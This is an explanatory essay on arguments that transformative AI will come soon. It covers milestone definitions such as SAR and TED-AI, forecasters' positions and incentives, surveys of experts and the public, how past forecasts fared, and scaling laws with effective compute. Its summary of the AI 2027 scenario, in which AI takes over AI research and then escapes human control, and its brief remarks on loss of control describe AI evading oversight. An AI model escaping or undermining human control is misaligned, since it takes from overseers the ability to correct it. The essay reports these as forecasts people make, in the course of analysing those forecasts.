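# The argument that transformative AI will arrive sooner than expected

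## Who expects transformative AI soon, and what they claim

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave the term roughly this sense in 2016. The definition depends on a system's effects, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities, and even a brilliant one wouldn't if nobody used it. The disputed claim is that such AI will arrive much sooner than the public and most experts suppose, within a few years rather than several decades.

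People who argue that transformative AI will arrive sooner than expected usually do so in four steps. First, forecasters have tended to underestimate AI. Second, the computing power behind AI models and the length of the tasks they can finish have both grown on fairly steady trends. Third, AI has begun to speed up the research that produces better AI. Fourth, a capable enough model would soon change the economy. Someone can accept the first three steps and still expect ordinary life to change slowly.

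Those who accept all four range from investors who want fewer rules to safety researchers who fear that people will lose control of the technology. Their number grew in the autumn of 2026. METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues brought their forecasts forward in response, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström was already revising his own, and wrote in *Timelines are getting crazy short* (2026) that enormous changes "may well happen within months rather than years".

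Expert opinion on when transformative AI will arrive changes quickly. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin says he prepared a programme on why experts had come to expect it later, but opinion shifted as he finished the research. He cites Andrej Karpathy, a well-known programmer, who said in October 2025 that AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) would need another decade to work properly. Two months later, Karpathy said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". The number of experts who expect transformative AI soon is therefore weak evidence, since the same experts may have answered differently a year earlier.

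The British statistician I. J. Good set out the core of the argument in 1965, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at every such task would design a better machine, which would design a better one again. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first such machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen. In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the American inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that technology improves exponentially because each generation of tools helps to make the next. As evidence, he pointed to a century of falling computing costs across several kinds of hardware. Kurzweil has predicted human-level AI in 2029 and, in 2045, a "singularity" after which change would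 be too fast for unaided people to follow. Neither man could show how fast each round of improvement would go, and people still disagree about it.

### The milestones

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a particular milestone, usually given as a probability distribution. People often do not say which milestone they mean, or use the same word for several.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the loosest of the labels. It usually means AI that can do about anything a human mind can, but there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, while other people require only that it match humans across a wide range of tests. *'We crossed that about 3 months ago'* (Hale, 2026) reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that AI had reached AGI about three months earlier,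 which would be around March 2026. Another podcaster, Dwarkesh Patel, expects superintelligence by 2030, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he calls it "totally wrong" to look at a system like GPT-6 and conclude that it can automate all white-collar work. Both men could be right if AGI means something less than a replacement for every office worker.

Lifland and colleagues, who work at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, use two narrower terms. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) is AI so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. The comparison assumes that the human researchers are the best in the world and work without any AI. A SAR might still be useless at other work, such as arguing a case in court. Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive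 tasks, and so could automate all white-collar work, though it might exist for some time while people still did most office work. The group now thinks a SAR is likely in 2027 and gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

Superintelligence sits at that level or above it. The term generally refers to a hypothetical system that exceeds human abilities across a very broad range of fields, as Hindustan Times explained in *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz defines it as AI that can do approximately everything better than you can, but in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) he also applies the word to a system that only automates AI research. American officials now use it even more loosely, and may apply it to an ordinary chatbot. In September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence",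 and the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presented the order as the start of an "era of super intelligence".

Because of these different meanings, two forecasters can expect the same events and still give very different dates for AI's arrival. Suppose both expect a company to train a SAR in late 2027 and a TED-AI to follow in 2029. They also expect most large firms to have rebuilt their work around it by 2036, and economic growth to have clearly left its old range by 2040. One forecaster says AI will "arrive" in 2027, because she thinks the rest follows from the SAR, while the other says 2040, because he counts only what he can find in the national accounts.

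Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027, while the researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Part of that gap comes from the different milestones, but the two also disagree about the same event. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked both how likely they thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo said more than 50%.

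### Laboratory, wide use, economy

Even a well-defined capability has three successive dates: when it first exists in a laboratory, when firms and households use it widely, and when its effects appear in output, wages or employment. Economists call the spread of a technology into use diffusion. The integration lag is the time organisations take to reorganise to use a capability once it exists.

Programmers adopted a new AI capability within weeks of its release. Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.5 in late November 2025, and by Wiblin's account tens of thousands of programmers discovered in December that they could leave it to work on substantial projects alone. Programming is close to a best case for fast adoption, because programmers work entirely on computers, can test a result at once, and often choose their own tools. A hospital that wanted to use the same model for diagnosis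 would first have to settle questions of liability, records and staffing.

Which date matters depends on what a person fears or hopes for. A finance minister planning for unemployment needs the later dates. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and formerly led AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, worries mostly about the laboratory date. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he explained why a system trained entirely inside a data centre might still outmatch people in the world outside. Mowshowitz's list of things people try to date includes a point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome. That point could come before most firms have used the system.

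The early forecasts are also conditional. Lifland and colleagues assume that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development, and Christiano's figures are for the current trajectory. If companies or governments did slow development and 2027 passed without a SAR, that would neither refute nor confirm the forecasts.

### When, whether it will be good, and whether to hurry

Each popular label describes a person's view on only one question about AI. An optimist expects advanced AI to be good on balance, and an accelerationist wants AI development to go faster. Either may expect advanced AI to arrive in 2027 or in 2060, and someone who expects it in 2027 may dread it.

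| Who | When? | Good on balance? | Hurry? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective accelerationists and Marc Andreessen | Andreessen: AGI is already here; the movement has no agreed date | Yes | Yes |
| Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | Very soon | Yes, if people stay in control | Keep building, but limit superintelligence |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | Very soon | Yes, if companies build it carefully | Slow down, without a pause |
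| Daniel Kokotajlo | Automated AI research more likely than not in 2027 | Probably not on the present course | Pause as soon as possible |
| Paul Christiano | About a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year | Grave danger on the present course | Pause work on better algorithms until laboratories are secure |
| Founders of Mechanize | Later; Erdil's median for full automation is 2040 | Yes | Yes, as of 2025 |
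| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Decades for the main economic effects | Depends on policy, as with other technologies | No special hurry or halt |

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among pseudonymous accounts on Twitter. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members had done much to raise concern about AI risk. The best-known founder wrote as Beff Jezos, and in December 2023 *Forbes* identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. Verdon and his co-writers took from physics the idea that living things and economies grow by capturing and using more energy. They saw AI as the next stage of that growth, thought people should advance it, and distrusted anyone who proposed to direct it centrally. The British philosopher Nick Land was a forerunner of the movement, and from the 1990s he described capitalism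 and technology as a single process escaping human control.

Andreessen brought these ideas to a wider audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. He listed Beff Jezos, Land and Kurzweil among its "patron saints" and argued that slowing AI causes deaths that AI would have prevented. The manifesto contains no forecast of when AGI will arrive, and his case for speed does not depend on one. Andreessen has since said that AGI has arrived.

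Altman argues both for building smarter AI and for limiting it. On the podcast of Andreessen's firm on 6 December 2026, he described himself as a "natural-born tech accelerationist" and said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity". Sanders (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* that he also said in that conversation that governments would need to limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people. His confidence that a company could start full recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI without human input) and have nothing go wrong was "not super-high". A week earlier, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and his colleague Greg Brockman had called it imperative to continue building smarter AI. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, quotes a statement in which Altman added that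 the limits on AI's intelligence could loosen as safety measures earned more confidence and as human abilities grew. The singularity has no agreed threshold, so nobody can check his claim that humanity is on the eve of it.

Amodei has long kept his distance from both accelerationists and safety advocates. In January, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he complained that both had failed to offer people something inspiring to fight for, and he warned against "doomerism", by which he meant thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. By September he wanted the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he still expected that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but he wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He had seen little sense in a pause in 2023,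 when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones, but he thinks current models would make the extra time worthwhile. He has taken modest steps to slow down. Landymore reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

Both men run companies that benefit from the belief that powerful AI is close, because it attracts investors. A limit on the pace of AI development may also suit whichever company is ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted that Altman and Elon Musk had welcomed Amodei's September proposal, and that Anthropic was then leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These interests are a reason to trust Altman's and Amodei's forecasts somewhat less, but the forecasts still deserve attention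 because both men see unreleased models before outsiders do.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues share Amodei's sense of urgency but reject his remedy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) replied that companies should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement. If China proved determined to race, the companies should resume as slowly as they could without losing. Christiano wants a narrower pause that would halt algorithmic progress until laboratories can protect their models and research secrets from theft. He thinks superintelligence within a year is less likely than not, with a one-in-three chance. He recently joined OpenAI's board but gave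 that estimate as a private citizen.

The founders of Mechanize want to speed up AI, but wanting this doesn't require expecting transformative AI soon. Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Matthew Barnett started the company in 2025 to automate all work in the economy. In an essay that year, *The Future of AI Is Already Written*, they argued that full automation is inevitable and that the real choice is whether to hasten it. Earlier that year, in April, Erdil and Besiroglu had appeared on Patel's podcast in an episode whose title put AGI 30 years away. Erdil, whom Patel introduced in November 2026 as a researcher at Google DeepMind, has since shortened his timeline but still thinks it is too early to pause.

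Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, disagree mainly about the later dates. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argued that organisations will take decades to absorb AI, however quickly laboratories improve it. They also doubted that superintelligence is a useful idea for planning, and preferred policies that make society resilient to many kinds of failure over stopping or restricting the technology. A SAR in 2027 would be evidence against their view of AI research, but would not by itself refute their claims about hospitals, courts and factories.

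## Have the public and the experts underestimated AI progress?

People who expect transformative AI soon often say that nearly everyone else underestimates AI progress. Surveys can show whether the public expects less than insiders do, but not which group is right. Forecasts whose dates have passed are better evidence on that question.

### What the public and insiders expect

In August 2026 Anthropic asked its own staff and a sample of American adults mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff who responded expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the adults. Over half of the staff also thought that by 2030 AI would be able to do at least 80% of the work they do now, while only 5% of American workers thought this about their own work.

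The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do today. They also had similar views of how AI affects employment, since in both groups the people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. They disagreed about how fast AI will improve and how much time it saves. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff but 26% of the other adults said that it cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less. PyTorchKR's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that when the economists fed each person's answers into a growth model, the median staff member's answers implied that the American economy would grow by 17.1% in 2030, and the median adult's implied 5.4%. Beliefs about time saved accounted for the largest part of that difference. Even 5.4% is more than twice the usual American growth rate.

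The 1,334 staff who answered can see models that outsiders can't, which is a reason to listen to them. But many of them presumably joined Anthropic because they already expected AI to matter a great deal, and they profit if it does. Much of their work is programming, which AI does unusually well, so their expectations for their own jobs are weak evidence about nursing jobs. The 10,980 adults are a better guide to public opinion, although few of them have probably thought much about what a Nobel-level discovery involves. Since very few people have ever done such a thing, 39% is not a low figure.

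The Pew Research Center has compared more than 5,000 American adults with about 1,000 AI experts, whom it found through AI conferences. The two groups differ widely, but mostly on whether AI will be good, and none of the figures below is a forecast of when transformative AI will arrive. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), 73% of experts and 23% of the public expect AI to have a positive effect on jobs, and for medical care the figures are 84% and 44%. The public is also more likely to think AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years (64%, against 39% of experts). In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned.

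Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, told Wiblin that 36% of the American public thought people were making too little of AI, while only 21% thought they were making too much of it. She also said that nearly 80% of experts thought Americans interact with AI several times a day or more, compared with 27% of adults who said they did. The experts may have been out of touch on this question, though some adults may not have noticed when they were using AI.

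### How past forecasts turned out

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament with 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI and climate, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier contests to forecast world affairs. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions that have since been settled. Four were about how well AI would do at competition mathematics, a broad multiple-choice exam, understanding long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad. On average across these four questions, the superforecasters had given a probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold medal that AI systems reached in July 2025, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

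Events that people give a 10% chance ought to happen one time in ten, so a single surprise of this kind would prove little. Four in a row look worse, but the four were not independent, since one unexpected improvement in language models could have produced them all.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel called LEAP. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) set it up to collect forecasts precise enough to check, as they describe in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. The panel has 339 experts from industry, universities and policy, and 60 superforecasters. Some of the superforecasters finished in the top 2% of a tournament run by an American intelligence research agency, according to the Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. A sample of the general public answers the same questions.

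Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP in August 2025 and later reviewed his own and others' forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts had been somewhat closer. Heads of AI companies had been a little too optimistic, and what they predicted would happen in six months usually took between six and 18. Of Todd's own five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he had given, while progress was much faster than he had predicted in the other two.

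A different group of 421 people made better forecasts in a survey on the website AI Digest around the start of 2025. Most were fairly new to the field, and half of the respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows that the group's median forecasts for the year were mostly close.

| Measure | Who forecast, and when | Forecast | Outcome |
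| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath (very hard problems with checkable answers) | AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | 40% by end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| FrontierMath | Todd, from August 2025 | 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | LEAP's median expert, late 2025 | 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed |
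| LiveCodeBench Pro | Todd, from August 2025 | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | 62% by end of 2025 | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | AI Digest respondents, around the start of 2025 | 88% by end of 2025 | 80.9% |

The two outcomes for LiveCodeBench Pro differ, but both are far above the forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives 33%, the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. A commenter on that post pointed out that the hard set had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Three more would have raised its score to 53%. When the panel answered, the best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The jump from one problem to five therefore exaggerates how much AI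 had improved. The experts were still badly wrong, because they had expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a score that it reached in a few weeks.

LEAP's next forecast of this kind was too low as well. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long a human expert needs. The best model at the time managed tasks of 1.5 hours. The Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median forecast as 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the improvement that the experts expected by December had arrived within three weeks of the survey's opening.

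The AI Digest results don't fit the claim that everybody underestimates AI. Its respondents already expected fast progress, and their forecasts for 2025 were roughly right, though they predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Short timelines don't explain their accuracy, since respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about the same as those who expected them later. As Epoch AI points out, a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

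One well-known forecast predicted faster progress than has occurred so far. In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and then escapes human control. By the AI Futures Project's own grading, which Todd cites, the world has moved 70–90% as fast as the story. If that pace held, an event that the story puts at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. The story described the course of events that the forecasters thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a small delay is roughly what they expected. Nobody can grade the story's most dramatic claims yet.

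### Mathematics

The biggest errors were in forecasts about mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences answered a survey that asked when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem comparable to a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven of these problems in 2000 and offered a million dollars for each. Todd reports that the median answer was about 2054.

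In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem of whether the standard equations for fluid flow always have smooth solutions. Todd writes that AI "seems to have" solved it, but that formal validation could take several years. If the solution is correct, AI did in 21 months what the researchers had expected to take about 30 years. By October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

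LEAP's experts were only slightly closer. Murphy and colleagues report that they gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially in solving one, by 2040. The news site Aigazine reports that they put the chance at 20% for 2030, and that 23% of them expected AI to master FrontierMath by then. Todd had put the chance of a Millennium-level solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict the breakthrough. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

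Todd's explanation of his own mistake probably applies to many of the others. He had assumed a wide gap between answering hard questions whose answers somebody already knows and having a new idea, but in mathematics the gap turned out to be narrow. That is strong evidence against the view that AI can only recombine what people have already worked out.

AI's progress in mathematics is weaker evidence about most jobs. A proof is right or wrong, and a computer can often check it, so a model can make thousands of attempts and learn from the ones that work, without having to run a clinical trial, persuade a client or wait for a crop to grow. A forecaster who raised her expectations as much for all other intellectual work as for mathematics would be assuming that mathematics is typical, when it may be the kind that suits AI best.

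AI researchers' long-range forecasts are also not very firm. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 of them when machines would have an even chance of outperforming people at every task, and the combined answer was 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had given 2060. The 2024 paper also reports a question about when all occupations would become fully automatable, for which the combined answer was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. People whose answers change by decades with the wording probably don't have a worked-out forecast in mind, and the 2054 date for mathematics may have been no firmer.

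### Why people might lag behind

One explanation is that people are bad at imagining exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by a similar factor each period. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria showed people an index of pollution that went 3, 7, 20, 55, 148 over five years, and asked what it would be five years later. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the answer is roughly 22,000. About nine in ten people guessed less than half that. For *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), the economists Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff tested a representative sample of Americans and offered them money for correct answers. About a third ignored compounding and treated growth as linear.

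Professionals make the same mistake. Todd admits he hadn't fully appreciated that, on a steady exponential trend, a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is equivalent to a later rise from 10% to 20%. He had expected something more like 10% to 12%.

But exponential growth bias explains only part of the forecasting record. Benchmark scores can't exceed 100%, so forecasters have to guess where the curve will flatten. The AI Digest respondents overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores partly because they expected them to keep climbing steeply. Todd's other mistake was about which trend would hold, not about compounding. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier rate, so he often forecast something halfway between. This was a sensible way to handle the uncertainty, but the faster trend continued, so those forecasts were too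 low.

Another explanation is that most people have seen little of the recent progress, because they judge AI by weak models or hardly use it. Altman said in August 2025 that before GPT-5's release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's free users were using a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before it answers) on a given day. In Anthropic's (2026) survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, about 6% used AI every day both at work and in private life.

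However, the public doesn't seem to rate current AI especially low, which counts against this explanation. In the same survey, 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as people at research, though some may have taken "research" to mean only looking things up. Sacher and colleagues found that American adults and Anthropic's staff largely agree about AI's present abilities. Light use of AI may better explain why so few adults report saving a lot of time. Someone who has never given AI a whole afternoon's work has no reason to expect it to take over most of a job by 2030.

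### Forecasts that were too early

Self-driving cars are the best-known recent example of experts expecting too much. In 2015 Chris Urmson, who then led Google's self-driving car project, said his team wanted to make sure that his 11-year-old son, who would be old enough for a driving licence in about four and a half years, would not need one. Ford promised in 2016 to have cars without steering wheels carrying paying passengers by 2021, but in 2022 it closed the company that was developing the software. Elon Musk said in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that there would be more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Neither prediction came true. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanded slowly to other cities.

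These people were right that the technology could work, but they misjudged how far a good demonstration is from a product. American drivers cause roughly one death for every 100 million miles they drive, so a self-driving car can complete thousands of faultless trips before anybody knows whether it is as safe as a human driver. The same problem will apply to AI in any job where a rare mistake does serious harm, but much less to mathematics or to a draft that someone will read before using it.

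Some AI predictions have missed their dates too. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent ones by September 2026 and counted one success, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses were Amodei's forecast that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's advice in 2016 to stop training radiologists. Five prominent predictions aren't enough to establish how accurate such people are in general. The results are also compatible with Todd's milder verdict on company leaders, because the ledger counts a forecast that comes true a few months late as a failure, while Todd would call it slightly too optimistic.

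The company leaders' financial interest may explain why their errors tend to be on the early side, although honest enthusiasm would have the same effect. A reader can add up to a year to a leader's six-month prediction rather than dismiss it. Todd also has a stake, since he argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. The finding that nearly everyone underestimated progress suits that view, though he includes himself among those who did.

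Many workers also expect more disruption than has arrived. In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that the average American worker sees a 20% chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years, rising to 25% among those who use AI at work. But when they compared occupations more and less exposed to AI, they found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs. In March 2026 they began asking workers who don't use AI as well, so those workers' two years run until 2028 and their fears could still prove justified. Hartley and colleagues found more fear among people who use AI at work, but Anthropic found less, with 54% of those who use it at work every day worried about job loss, against 70% of people who never use it. Anthropic asked about AI-caused job loss as a general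 worry, while Hartley and colleagues asked people how likely they were to lose their own job, and people may think AI is bad for workers while feeling fairly safe themselves.

Todd notes that he and most others correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The clearest underestimates were of what AI can do in tests and in mathematics.

### Whether past caution says anything about the next forecast

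Expert panels still put human-level AI decades away. In a survey conducted in April and May 2026 and published in June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP when a commercially available system would be able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in each job, measured against professionals' performance in 2025, and must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert said 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

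Both dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists. The Institute first asked how likely this was, and the median answer in both groups was 80%. It then asked for the year, assuming it would happen. An expert who held all of the median views would put the overall chance at 50% only when the conditional probability reached 62.5% (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), somewhere between 2050 and 2065.

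The wording also requires people to predict what a panel will conclude, and a panel might be slow to agree or never agree. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* raised this problem with another LEAP question and argued that respondents had probably misread it. The LEAP team changed how its document described the question but said that its main findings stood.

The same panel was too cautious about benchmarks, and there is a good argument for moving the 2050 date earlier as a result. A forecaster who expects to bring her date forward next year ought to bring it forward now, so a well-calibrated group should revise in both directions about equally. These groups have mostly revised toward earlier dates and greater impact. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI researchers' date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. From mid-2025 to the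 spring of 2026, LEAP's superforecasters raised their rating of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89 on a ten-point scale, and the experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. On that scale, 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The panel also underestimated AI twice within six months, first on programming problems and then on the length of tasks.

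But these revisions all come from a few years in which AI happened to do well, and over a longer period forecasts have been wrong in both directions. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but overestimated climate technology. The amount of carbon dioxide they expected machines to be capturing from the air by 2024 was at least 30 times the real amount. So readers can't correct the participants' forecasts by assuming that they underestimate new technology in general.

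In a more direct test, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate the tournament's participants were on short-run questions and how they viewed long-run risks to humanity, including those from AI. Similarly, the dates AI Digest respondents gave for human-level machines had little to do with how well they forecast the next year.

An expert panel's forecast of next year's benchmark scores is therefore probably too low. The case for moving the panel's 2050 date earlier is weaker, because that milestone depends on the price of running the system and on the hardest office occupation as well as the easiest. A better reason to expect the panel to give an earlier date next time is that it answered before September's mathematics results and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed.

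In the 2022 tournament, individual experts and superforecasters also failed to beat a simple formula that extended the existing trend, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly. Even so, anyone who wants to improve on the experts' dates has reason to start with the trends.

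## Forecasting from computing power and better algorithms

The oldest of these trends is the growth of computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec, and later Kurzweil, projected it forward to the year when an affordable computer would match their estimates of the brain's processing power. Neither had a good way to work out how much a program would improve with more computing power, a question researchers partly answered in 2020.

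### Scaling laws

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how developers score these predictions. For example, they give the model the words "I really like" and look up the probability it assigns to the next word in the text, "chocolate". They take the negative natural logarithm of each such probability and average the results over a test text. Researchers call this average the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. The loss is 0.69 if the model gives every correct token a 50% chance, and 0.11 if it gives each a 90% chance.

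In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues showed that loss falls smoothly as a power of the computing power (or "compute") that developers use in training. A common form of the law is:

L = E + k / C^a

L is the loss and C is training compute, counted in arithmetic operations. E is a floor on the loss, which exists because text is partly unpredictable. Researchers estimate k and a by training many models of different sizes. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in 2022, and their results imply that a is about 0.15 if developers enlarge the model and its training text together. Ten times more compute then removes about 30% of the gap between the loss and the floor. The next tenfold increase removes about 30% of the remaining gap, which is a smaller amount. To make loss fall by the same amount every year, a developer must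 multiply compute by a larger factor each year.

### Effective compute

Developers can also reach the same loss with less compute by using better algorithms or better training text. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If a new method needs a third as much compute as an old one, 100 units of compute with the new method count as 300 with the old.

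Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that pretraining has become about three times more efficient each year. If both trends continue for four years, effective compute grows about 50,000-fold:

| | Growth per year | Growth over four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | 5× | 625× |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3× | 81× |
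| Effective compute | 15× | 50,625× |

That is a little under five orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. With the exponent above, it would remove about four-fifths of the gap between today's loss and the floor.

The compute figure is fairly reliable, because outsiders can estimate it from the number of chips and the length of a training run, but the efficiency figure is much less certain. In May 2025, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* guessed that efficiency was improving about 4.5-fold a year when measured on useful tasks, including gains from training after pretraining, but somewhat less than threefold a year when measured by loss alone.

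Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on different combinations of training recipes and text collections, using one published recipe and one public collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models' scores on fairly easy benchmarks and found that better text had made training 12 times more efficient and better recipes 3.7 times. Together, these gains come to about 44-fold in six years, or roughly 1.9-fold a year. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, effective compute would grow about 8,000-fold in four years, compared with about 250,000-fold at Redwood Research's rate of 4.5-fold a year.

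Some of the disagreement probably comes from the size of the models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a method that makes a small training run 1.1 times as efficient and a very large one four times as efficient. Patel and Han used about two million times less compute than outsiders think GPT-4 needed, so their experiment would miss most of the benefit of such a method. They also think that research on model design mattered mainly because it made enormous training runs possible. If many improvements help only at large scale, the two factors in the calculation aren't independent, and a slowdown in compute would also slow the measured gains in efficiency.

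### Aschenbrenner's extrapolation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known forecast of this kind in his essay series *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He estimated that between GPT-2, released in 2019, and GPT-4, released in 2023, training compute grew by 3.5 to 4 orders of magnitude and gains in algorithmic efficiency added one or two more. In that time, he wrote, the models went from the level of a preschool child to that of a smart high-school student.

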